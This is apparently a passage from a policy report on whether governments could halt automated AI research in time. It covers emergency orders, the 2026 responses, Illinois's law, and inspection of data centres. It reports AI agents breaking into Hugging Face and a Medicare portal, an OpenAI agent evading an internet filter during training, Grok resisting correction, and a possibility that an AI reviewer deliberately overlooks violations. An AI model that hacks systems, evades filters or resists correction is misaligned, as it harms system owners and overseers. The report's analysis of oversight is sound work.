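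But the directive would slow research less as AI took over more of the work. Copies of a model running in an American data centre have no nationality, so a company could legally keep them doing research with only a few American supervisors. Withdrawing a popular model from customers might even free some of the company's chips for research. The directive would therefore have the least effect in the situation that matters most here, when a company has automated nearly all its research and no longer depends on customers or foreign staff.

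### What else could reach a developer

Perez surveyed forty AI laws and other governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that set up voluntary reviews and expressly withheld authority for compulsory licensing. A government that wanted to act immediately would mostly have to use powers meant for other purposes.

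Export controls are the most flexible of these powers in the United States. They apply more clearly to a model's weights than to its answers, because the weights are the technology itself. The Commerce Department would therefore take less legal risk than it did in June if it stopped a company from sending a new model to its data centres abroad. It would have more trouble stopping the company from running that model inside the United States. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, but their exemption for informational materials might well protect a chatbot's output.

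The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk that the tests reveal. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, order its withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. A withdrawal order would also have little effect on a Californian company that kept its best system for its own research.

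Courts can act within a day. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days, and follow it with a longer injunction. But someone has to sue and show that the developer is probably breaking a law and causing harm that money could not repair. If an AI agent broke into a company's computers, the company could sue under the main American law against hacking. The judge would probably order the developer to keep its agents off the company's computers, but that order would not stop the developer from improving the agents.

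### The chip rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department used its export powers again on 16 November 2026, this time to restrict access to computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company based in China or certain other countries more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for such a customer.

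National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this rule as a specific response to Chinese companies renting the best American chips abroad, and no AI incident prompted it. The companies had been unable to buy these chips since October 2023 but had apparently been free to rent them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

A scandal may have influenced the rule's timing. On 29 October the New York Times reported on links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to get restricted chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November, although Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the affair increased scrutiny of the administration's chip policy. The rule appeared 18 days after the first report, but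 that does not show that the scandal caused it. Officials had probably begun work on its 132-page text well before October, and *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) reports that agencies were split over whether to issue it at all.

The department made the decision less than three weeks after the scandal, but three years after the loophole appeared. It made the rule effective on publication and invited comments afterwards, instead of consulting first as usual, but existing data centre arrangements have a 90-day transition period, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale doubts the legal authority for the rule, because the department had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export and had supported the bill on remote access.

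The rule could slow AI research at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. An American developer can carry on as before.

### Speed, legality and how long an order lasts

| Measure | Time to the order | How long it lasted | Legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| German reactors (Biblis) | 7 days after the accident | 3 months, then a permanent statute | Unlawful, after almost 2 years |
| Gulf drilling | 38 days after the explosion | 137 days, with a 20-day gap | First order blocked after 25 days |
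| Boeing 737 MAX | 3 days after the second crash | 20 months | None succeeded |
| Gain-of-function funding | About 4 months after the accidents | 38 months | None succeeded |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 10 days after the data leak | 29 days | None before it was lifted |
| Fable and Mythos | 3 days after the release | 18 days | Customer sued a week before it was lifted |

The median time to an order is between 7 and 10 days, compared with at least 257 days for the legislatures in the previous section. Like the list of statutes, this list leaves out cases where officials did nothing, as after the first 737 MAX crash. Even the slowest order listed took only about four months.

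The two measures that lasted longest had the strongest legal basis. Aviation law gives the regulator power to ground unsafe aircraft, and a government can usually decline to fund new research. Officials who stretched a power, or gave poor reasons for using it, were open to legal challenge. But losing in court did not always undo a restriction's effects. The German ruling came far too late to restart the reactors, and the Gulf injunction led to hardly any drilling.

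Companies might obey less readily if they thought they were months away from a decisive lead in AI. They would have the money to sue, and the Gulf case took only 15 days from lawsuit to injunction. An order to halt research would probably need good reasons from the start, and officials would need time to prepare them unless they had done so beforehand.

Another reason the AI orders were short is that both ended after the company fixed a particular defect. One company added an age check and privacy notices, and the other improved its filter. An accelerating research programme may have no comparable defect. If a government halted it because of a jailbreak or a break-in, the company could fix that problem within weeks and ask to resume. The research would then continue from where it had stopped, and the public might believe that the government had dealt with the danger.

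Germany avoided this by using the moratorium to gain time to pass a statute. The same approach might work for AI even if the first order was legally weak, but the order would have to survive for the several months a legislature would need, which is far longer than 18 days.

Abrupt orders also do harm that could slow the next response. The think tank CEPA points out that withdrawing Mythos took a defensive tool away from the people protecting computer systems, and Lawfare reports a loss of trust among users abroad that will be hard to repair. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, worry more that companies will stop sharing information with the government. If a developer found that its next model could help to make biological weapons, and no law required it to report this, its executives might hesitate to volunteer the information. Anthropic had to withdraw its two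 newest models after researchers at one of its own investors found a weakness in one of them. A government's ability to act within a few days is much less useful if companies respond by keeping the next problem to themselves for three months.

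## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI realised on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and told the public the next day. By 4 December, 137 days after that discovery, Congress had several bills to restrict AI development but had not agreed on which ideas could become law, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). By then, six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, some had paused part of their own work, and voters had elected a Congress that was keener to regulate them.

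| Date in 2026 | Days since 20 July | What happened | Legally binding? | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 3 | House members introduced the kill-switch bill | No, only a bill | Would allow emergency shutdowns |
| 23 September | 65 | Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No, only a bill | Would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
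| 29 September | 71 | President Trump and six companies signed an accord | No | No limit; companies promised checks and audits |
| 30 September | 72 | An official confirmed a federal trade investigation | Can compel evidence | No limit |
| 4 October | 76 | Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" | No | No limit; report due in 120 days |
| 3 November | 106 | Democrats won both houses of Congress | No | None before January |
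| 16 November | 119 | The Commerce Department restricted renting chips abroad | Yes | Less computing power for Chinese companies |
| 3 December | 136 | The White House and the companies set dates for the accord | No | No limit |

Only the chip rule was both binding and a limit on development, and the government adopted it because of Chinese companies, not runaway agents.

### A bill within three days

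Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the kill-switch bill two days after the public learned whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the bill lets a cybersecurity agency decide which companies, models and incidents it would cover. Leaving those decisions for later makes a bill quicker to write, but the agency would have to make them before the law could work.

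In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. But the kill-switch bill was still a proposal in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

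### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, went much further. On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). No other prominent American politician had yet called for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders's office cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a reason for the bill, MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day.

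The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers any system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, describes a broader ban that also covers systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Courts would go by the text of the bill, and a company facing a ban would have a strong incentive to argue that its system was not quite superhuman.

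The pause covers "advanced" systems, which the bill defines as those trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose a systemic risk. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed this threshold in 2023, so the pause would probably cover every leading model of 2026. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause, or deploy any that they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

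As Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for 10 years. A company that broke the rules could be forced to dissolve, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

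Stopping first and writing the rules afterwards would save a lot of time, and Germany's reactor moratorium worked in much the same way. But the German orders were limited to three months, whereas this pause would last until the government had built a new cabinet department. A president who opposed AI could extend the pause by leaving jobs at the department unfilled, and one who opposed the pause could end it by rushing out weak rules.

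If companies obeyed, the pause would interrupt an intelligence explosion when a company trains a better successor. But the threshold is weak because better algorithms let companies train an equally capable system with fewer operations. The bill would let the head of the new department adjust the threshold only once a year. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software becomes more than a hundred times as good in the final twelve months. If research on smaller systems continued at close to that speed, companies could train very capable ones without reaching the threshold.

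The bill deals with part of this problem by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these characteristics as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Officials might interpret the last of these to cover a coding agent that rewrites its own tools, which agents can already do.

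Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The day before Sanders introduced it, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, had praised the kill-switch bill in July. He credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". After past disasters, legislators also found it much harder to support a halt than a safety condition.

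### The accord and the trade investigation

On 4 August, the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to a meeting meant to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Eight weeks later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of those five companies and Elon Musk of xAI.

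The accord is one page long. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it too, and have an independent board committee make sure any problems are fixed. Companies are also asked to ensure that models do not hack or gain unintended access to computer systems, clearly a response to the summer's break-ins. But the companies choose their own auditors and tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

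Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The same day, he also signed two executive orders, which did bind officials. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), one required them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and the other revamped a government website.

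Even these voluntary promises will take months to carry out. The companies and the White House did not settle the main dates until 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, four months after they signed the accord and more than six months after OpenAI traced the attack. None of these commitments limits how much of their research the companies can automate.

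The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can compel companies to cooperate. Baker Botts expects its investigation of the leading AI companies to require executives to testify and hand over documents. The firm links the investigation to the break-ins, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the investigation is doubtful evidence of how quickly the government responded. The commission is also looking for unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company can automate its research without deceiving customers.

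Governments elsewhere moved in different directions. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, a date legislators had set two years earlier. A week after OpenAI traced the attack, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI until at least December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In Britain, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill.

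### What the companies paused on their own

The companies could stop parts of their own work without asking anyone, and they did so much sooner than Congress could have made them.

| Trigger | What the company stopped | Days from trigger to announcement | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack, 20 July | Internal work on its unreleased Astra model that did not meet stronger controls | 18 | Not announced |
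| The same attack | Some training of its latest models before release | 29 | Two weeks, but until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic disclosed three break-ins, 30 July | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some riskier training | 32 | Several weeks for the training |
| An OpenAI agent evaded an internet filter, 20 September | All other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | 5 at most | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |

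Reuters reported the first of these steps in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but the pause may have begun earlier.

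OpenAI's September pause was the quickest and the broadest. The Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in training had got around a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. If that was the reason, OpenAI took weeks or months to respond.

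This pause is also the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. An AI system needs tools to run code and start experiments, so it cannot do much research without them. If OpenAI applied the pause as described, its most capable models could not have worked on their successors while it lasted. The August pauses stopped some training but did not clearly stop existing models from doing research.

On 3 September, Sanders's office complained that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to honour its promises to pause if AI became too dangerous. That was a little unfair, since OpenAI had just paused part of its training for two weeks. But OpenAI had decided for itself when the danger was over. It resumed preparations for its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on the day of the complaint. Its competitors could keep working during the pause, and its promises did not legally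 require it to wait longer.

### The November elections

The elections of 3 November made federal legislation more likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 Senate majority. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called those issues a "crucial or major factor". In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast.

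It's hard to know how many of these voters were worried about superintelligence, because the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their noise and possible effect on electricity bills. Voters also approved local measures restricting data centres. Crowell & Moring says more than 40 passed, whereas Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of about 33 out of 45 and attributes them mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These measures could slow the construction of new data centres, but a software-driven intelligence explosion would not need new ones.

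Someone can also think AI is developing too fast without wanting to stop it. The AP-NORC result suggests that politicians could restrict AI without defying most of the public. It doesn't show that voters would accept the downsides of a halt, such as falling share prices or a smaller lead over China.

The new Congress will have many draft bills to choose from. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, before the Hugging Face attack. It would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders restricting a model's development or internal use. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been rewriting it to add audit and disclosure rules for companies whose AI develops its own successors largely without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not yet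 agreed to her changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Other bills would make companies liable for hacking by their agents or set security standards for organisations that use them. Two of these proposals target the process that could produce an intelligence explosion, but no one has settled how they would work together. Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal rules should override state laws. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

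The biggest obstacle is probably President Trump, who has opposed most measures that might slow the industry. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's term runs until January 2029, two and a half years after OpenAI traced the attack.

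### Too slow, or not yet frightened?

The months after July give little reason to hope that laws will arrive in time. Lieu and Moran introduced a bill within three days, and the FRONTIER Act already existed. The heads of several AI companies were asking for more government oversight, whereas the oil and chemical industries had strong reasons to resist Superfund. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. If Congress could not pass even a modest restriction in such favorable conditions, it might not pass a drastic one during an intelligence explosion.

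But 137 days is not an unusual wait. Of the seven disasters in the earlier table that led to a law or a successful vote, only the Christchurch shootings did so within that time. If Congress took the median of 257 days, it would act on about 3 April 2027. If it took 17 months, the figure from the wider list, it would act in December 2027. We would therefore expect no law by early December 2026 whether Congress was moving at its usual pace or was never going to act.

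The incidents of 2026 were also much milder than most of those disasters. Agents broke into computers and read files, but they didn't kill anyone or leave a city without power. Sanders spoke of a future catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. A break-in at a company most voters had never heard of was unlikely to have the same effect as a disaster of that size.

This makes the period a poor test of how a government would respond to a disaster. It is a better test of whether people can become concerned without one, and there the evidence is fairly encouraging. Within five months, calls for a pause spread from campaigners and AI researchers to Congress, and some Republicans joined Democrats in proposing to slow development. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus intends to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence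 agencies to find out why a system malfunctioned or how it was compromised, and to advise Congress. If the companies cooperate, that could shorten both the disclosure lag and the decision lag.

Concern may still fade or fail to produce laws. In the week of 4 December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement drew enormous crowds and persuaded the House to pass a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to the freeze.

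Congress would at least be better prepared for a disaster in the spring of 2027 than it was in July 2026. Members would have several draft bills, a caucus that had studied earlier incidents, and a majority interested in regulation. They might pass a bill within weeks. For it to become law, the disaster would also have to change the president's mind, or the minds of about 42 Republicans in Congress.

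## From a legal order to an actual halt

A law against automated AI research would not stop the research on the day the president signed it. The law might take effect months later, and officials might have to write detailed rules before anyone knew exactly what it covered. Companies might sue. Inspectors would then have to find the computers doing the forbidden work and check that they had stopped. These steps make up the compliance lag. The lag was less than five hours when Anthropic withdrew two models from its customers in June 2026, but stopping research inside a company and confirming the halt would probably take much longer.

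### Illinois's eighteen-month wait

Illinois passed a law on advanced AI quickly but gave companies a long time to comply. Both houses approved SB 315 almost unanimously in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*, and the governor signed it on 6 July. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits of the largest developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

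The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, 179 days after the governor signed it. From then on, developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must file a statement with the state before they develop or run an advanced model there. But they do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028, 544 days after the signing, and the first audit reports may come later.

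A law to halt research could take effect almost at once, as New Zealand's gun ban did, because stopping work takes less preparation than writing a safety framework or learning to audit one. But officials sometimes allow a delay even in an emergency. On 6 July 2013 a train derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Perez records that 27 days later the American rail regulator issued an emergency order on securing unattended trains, which took effect after another 30 days.

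A halt would also need stronger penalties than Illinois chose. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It applies in full only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. Failing to file the statement costs $1,000 a day. The act does not let officials order a developer to halt, and a company close to a decisive lead in AI might pay the fines and continue.

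Officials in Illinois still have to design the reporting system and the filing forms. Officials writing rules for a halt would have to settle harder questions, such as whether a company may fix a security flaw in a model it already sells, or run safety experiments that might also make its models more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) examines how governments could enforce an international ban on some AI research, but leaves open which research the ban should cover. Until officials settled these questions, cautious companies might stop everything while others continued any work they thought they could defend.

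### Obeying the letter of an order

Lawsuits could suspend a halt or greatly weaken it. Early in LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that automatically copied data from its site, a judge ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ. LinkedIn eventually won, but the dispute lasted more than five years. An AI company that won a similar temporary order could continue its research while the courts considered the law, and might finish it before they ruled.

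A company can also obey an order without doing what the judge wanted. In a case brought by Epic Games, a court required Apple to let app developers link to payment pages outside its app store. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, limited where the links could appear, and added a warning screen that the judge found was designed to deter customers. The judge held Apple in contempt in 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order when the text doesn't mention the company's conduct. An AI company under a ban on large training runs might split one run into several smaller ones, or describe training as testing.

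Even when an order is clear, compliance may be hard to check. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission gave Everalbum, a photo storage company, 90 days to delete models it had trained on its users' photographs without proper consent. A similar order gave the pharmacy chain Rite Aid 45 days. Both companies had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, but Perez points out that outsiders cannot readily verify such a claim. Someone can copy a model's weights quickly, and further training can make the copy hard to recognise.

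### Most harmful AI systems kept running

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often harmful AI systems are stopped. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

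Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. Perez counted something as a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop.

A technical cutoff inside the system caused only 32 of the 241 stops. Private organisations' own decisions accounted for 76, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. People usually stopped these systems by deciding to withdraw or restrict them, so a reliable off switch would not have been enough.

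Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop would have required either a legal power that nobody had or technology that nobody had built. Which of these was missing depended heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share with legal authority missing |
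|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, also usually lacked the technology for a stop. It was missing in 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent. However, 23 of those 30 systems were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the study has little evidence about systems like an automated AI researcher. Only two systems in the set resisted being stopped. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The database snapshot dates from May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.

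Perez acknowledges several limitations. The database covers only reported incidents, and people seldom report harms that were quietly prevented, so the 80% figure probably exaggerates how rare stops are. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. He also chose to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Someone who thought the main obstacle was the lack of reliable screening technology would count many of these cases as technical problems instead.

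The study therefore gives better evidence that stops are uncommon than it does about the reasons. It also measures only whether a stop happened, not how long it took.

### Withdrawing a product and halting research

An intelligence explosion depends on research inside a company, but most existing powers to stop AI concern the products a company sells. Of the seven instruments with binding stopping requirements in Perez's survey of forty, only three provide a way to stop a system that is already running:

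- The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives it to the organisations that use those systems, not to a public authority.
- In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because no particular institution is responsible for it.
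- Vietnam's authorities can require a company to suspend a system temporarily after a serious incident.

The other four mainly let officials suspend a service or restrict its use. In the survey, only voluntary instruments, such as the companies' own safety frameworks, include commitments to hold back the development of a dangerous model.

Withdrawing a product is also much easier to confirm than stopping research. Anyone can check that a chatbot no longer answers, but outsiders cannot see whether a company's researchers, human or automated, have stopped working. Under the kind of international agreement Scher considers, developers could keep providing existing models while research on better ones stopped. Their data centres would stay busy, so inspectors would have to distinguish chips used to answer customers' questions from chips used to design the next model.

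### Why enforcement starts with data centres

Large data centres are still the best place to begin. Scher notes that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. A site with many thousands of chips needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and satellites can photograph it. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so officials could use sales records to find large buyers. If a company refused to comply, the government could cut power to its data centres.

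*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors first exclude computers too small for a large training run, such as personal computers, and then check that nobody is using the rest for such a run. It argues for focusing on large training runs because people do not yet understand the dangers well enough to write a rule against dangerous AI itself.

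A ban on large training runs would miss much of the relevant research. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. That is around 10^21 operations in total, or one ten-thousandth of the threshold in Sanders's bill. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

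Researchers who want to advance the best systems eventually need a big data centre to test their ideas at full scale. Closing big data centres to research would stop those tests, even if people kept coming up with new ideas elsewhere.

Automation makes hidden research more worrying. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. At that rate, a secret site with a thousandth as many chips could do the work of 20,000. But if experiments must grow with the largest models to stay useful, the site would have almost no way to test new ideas.

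### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check what large data centres are doing. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips that record their activity, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

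The sensors would help inspectors audit what an operator declares its chips have been doing. Inspectors would rerun some of the declared work on computers they trust and check whether the results match. They would then add up the computing power that all the declared work should have taken and compare it with the total implied by the power readings. A large gap would suggest that the chips were also doing something the operator did not declare.

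Much of this equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually build all six layers, but expect that companies and states could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, so governments would have to rely mostly on them at first after a sudden disaster.

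A research halt also requires inspectors to know what the work is for. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including reviewing the code used in training, checking the output of AI systems for signs of forbidden research, and restricting chips to approved models. AI could do much of the reviewing without revealing trade secrets to human inspectors. But someone might trick the AI reviewer, or it might deliberately overlook violations.

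Inspectors stationed at the company would help if they had enough access. Illinois's auditors are allowed to see everything reasonably necessary for their work, but the company can forbid them to take notes or remove documents. Enforcing a halt would also require a right to inspect undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries demand an inspection of any facility in a member country at short notice, though Scher notes that no country has ever used this right.

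Governments could pay people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. This works only if people know about the forbidden research. A secret project that once needed hundreds of staff might need only a few after AI took over most of the work, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer who might come forward.

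### When other developers carry on

If one country halted AI research, developers elsewhere could continue. Courts disagree about how far their orders can reach, even against a single company. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, but the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in another case. An American court could punish an American company for moving forbidden research abroad, but it would have little power over an independent Chinese competitor.

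Baker and colleagues warn that governments may refuse to restrict their own developers unless they can check that rivals are doing the same. They also point out that the attacks of 11 September and the Cuban Missile Crisis led to fairly quick international cooperation, even between the United States and the Soviet Union. The nuclear test ban came more than nine years after the Castle Bravo test, but less than a year after the Cuban crisis. A disaster that frightened several governments at once might therefore shorten negotiations considerably, although they would still have to agree on inspections.

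Open-weight models are harder to restrict because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that these models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A government can order a developer to stop publishing new models, but it cannot recall copies that people around the world already have. If one of those models were good enough to automate AI research, anyone with enough chips could use it to continue that research.

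Still, slowing the leading developers would lengthen the remaining time even if nobody else stopped. Chan and colleagues' calculation gives a rough idea of how much. Sixteen months after full automation, the leader has completed seven doublings of software quality, or 31.5 months of progress at today's pace. If the government halted the leader then, a competitor that started four months behind and never automated its research would have made 12 months of progress and would need another 19.5 months to catch up. A competitor that had automated its research just as fully would need only four months.

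The delay might be longer in practice, because competitors would lose some of the help they get from the leaders' published research and from training on the outputs of the leaders' models. A criminal ban in many countries would slow research further. Scher guesses that if governments enforced such a ban credibly, total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law, but calls this figure speculative. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed such a ban.

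## Comparing the timescales: a worked calculation

In Chan and colleagues' central calculation, AI progress becomes ten times as fast as today about seventeen months after AI systems take over all of a company's research. On that timeline, an emergency order would usually come in time. A law that took eight months would come in time only if the incident happened early, and one that took seventeen months would almost always be late. These results depend heavily on the returns to research effort, which nobody has measured well. Some reasonable values would give almost any legislature enough time.

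The seventeen months start at full automation, which no company had reached by late 2026, so any time left before full automation is added to them. If full automation were two years away, a legislature would have more than three years to respond to an incident today.

### Four responses on one calendar

Four past responses can serve as benchmarks. A week after Fukushima, Germany ordered its oldest reactors to close. The United States passed the PATRIOT Act in about 45 days, its 1938 drug safety act in a little over eight months, and the Oil Pollution Act in about seventeen months. These benchmarks are optimistic because the government acted in all four cases.

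The response lag includes time for disclosure and compliance as well as for the decision. A slow but realistic disclosure lag is 84 days, which is how long it took Australia's government to learn that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal. For the compliance lag, this calculation uses the 30 days before the American rail regulator's emergency order took effect after Lac-Mégantic. Together they add 114 days, or almost four months, to each response.

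The table shows which restrictions would come in time after incidents at different stages. It takes the doublings of software quality from Chan and colleagues' calculation, in which the doubling time starts at 4.5 months. The deadline is the end of the ninth doubling, when the pace has just passed tenfold.

| Months from full automation to the incident | Doublings completed | Pace then (today = 1) | Months left | In time with no other delay | In time with 114 more days |
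|---|---|---|---|---|---|
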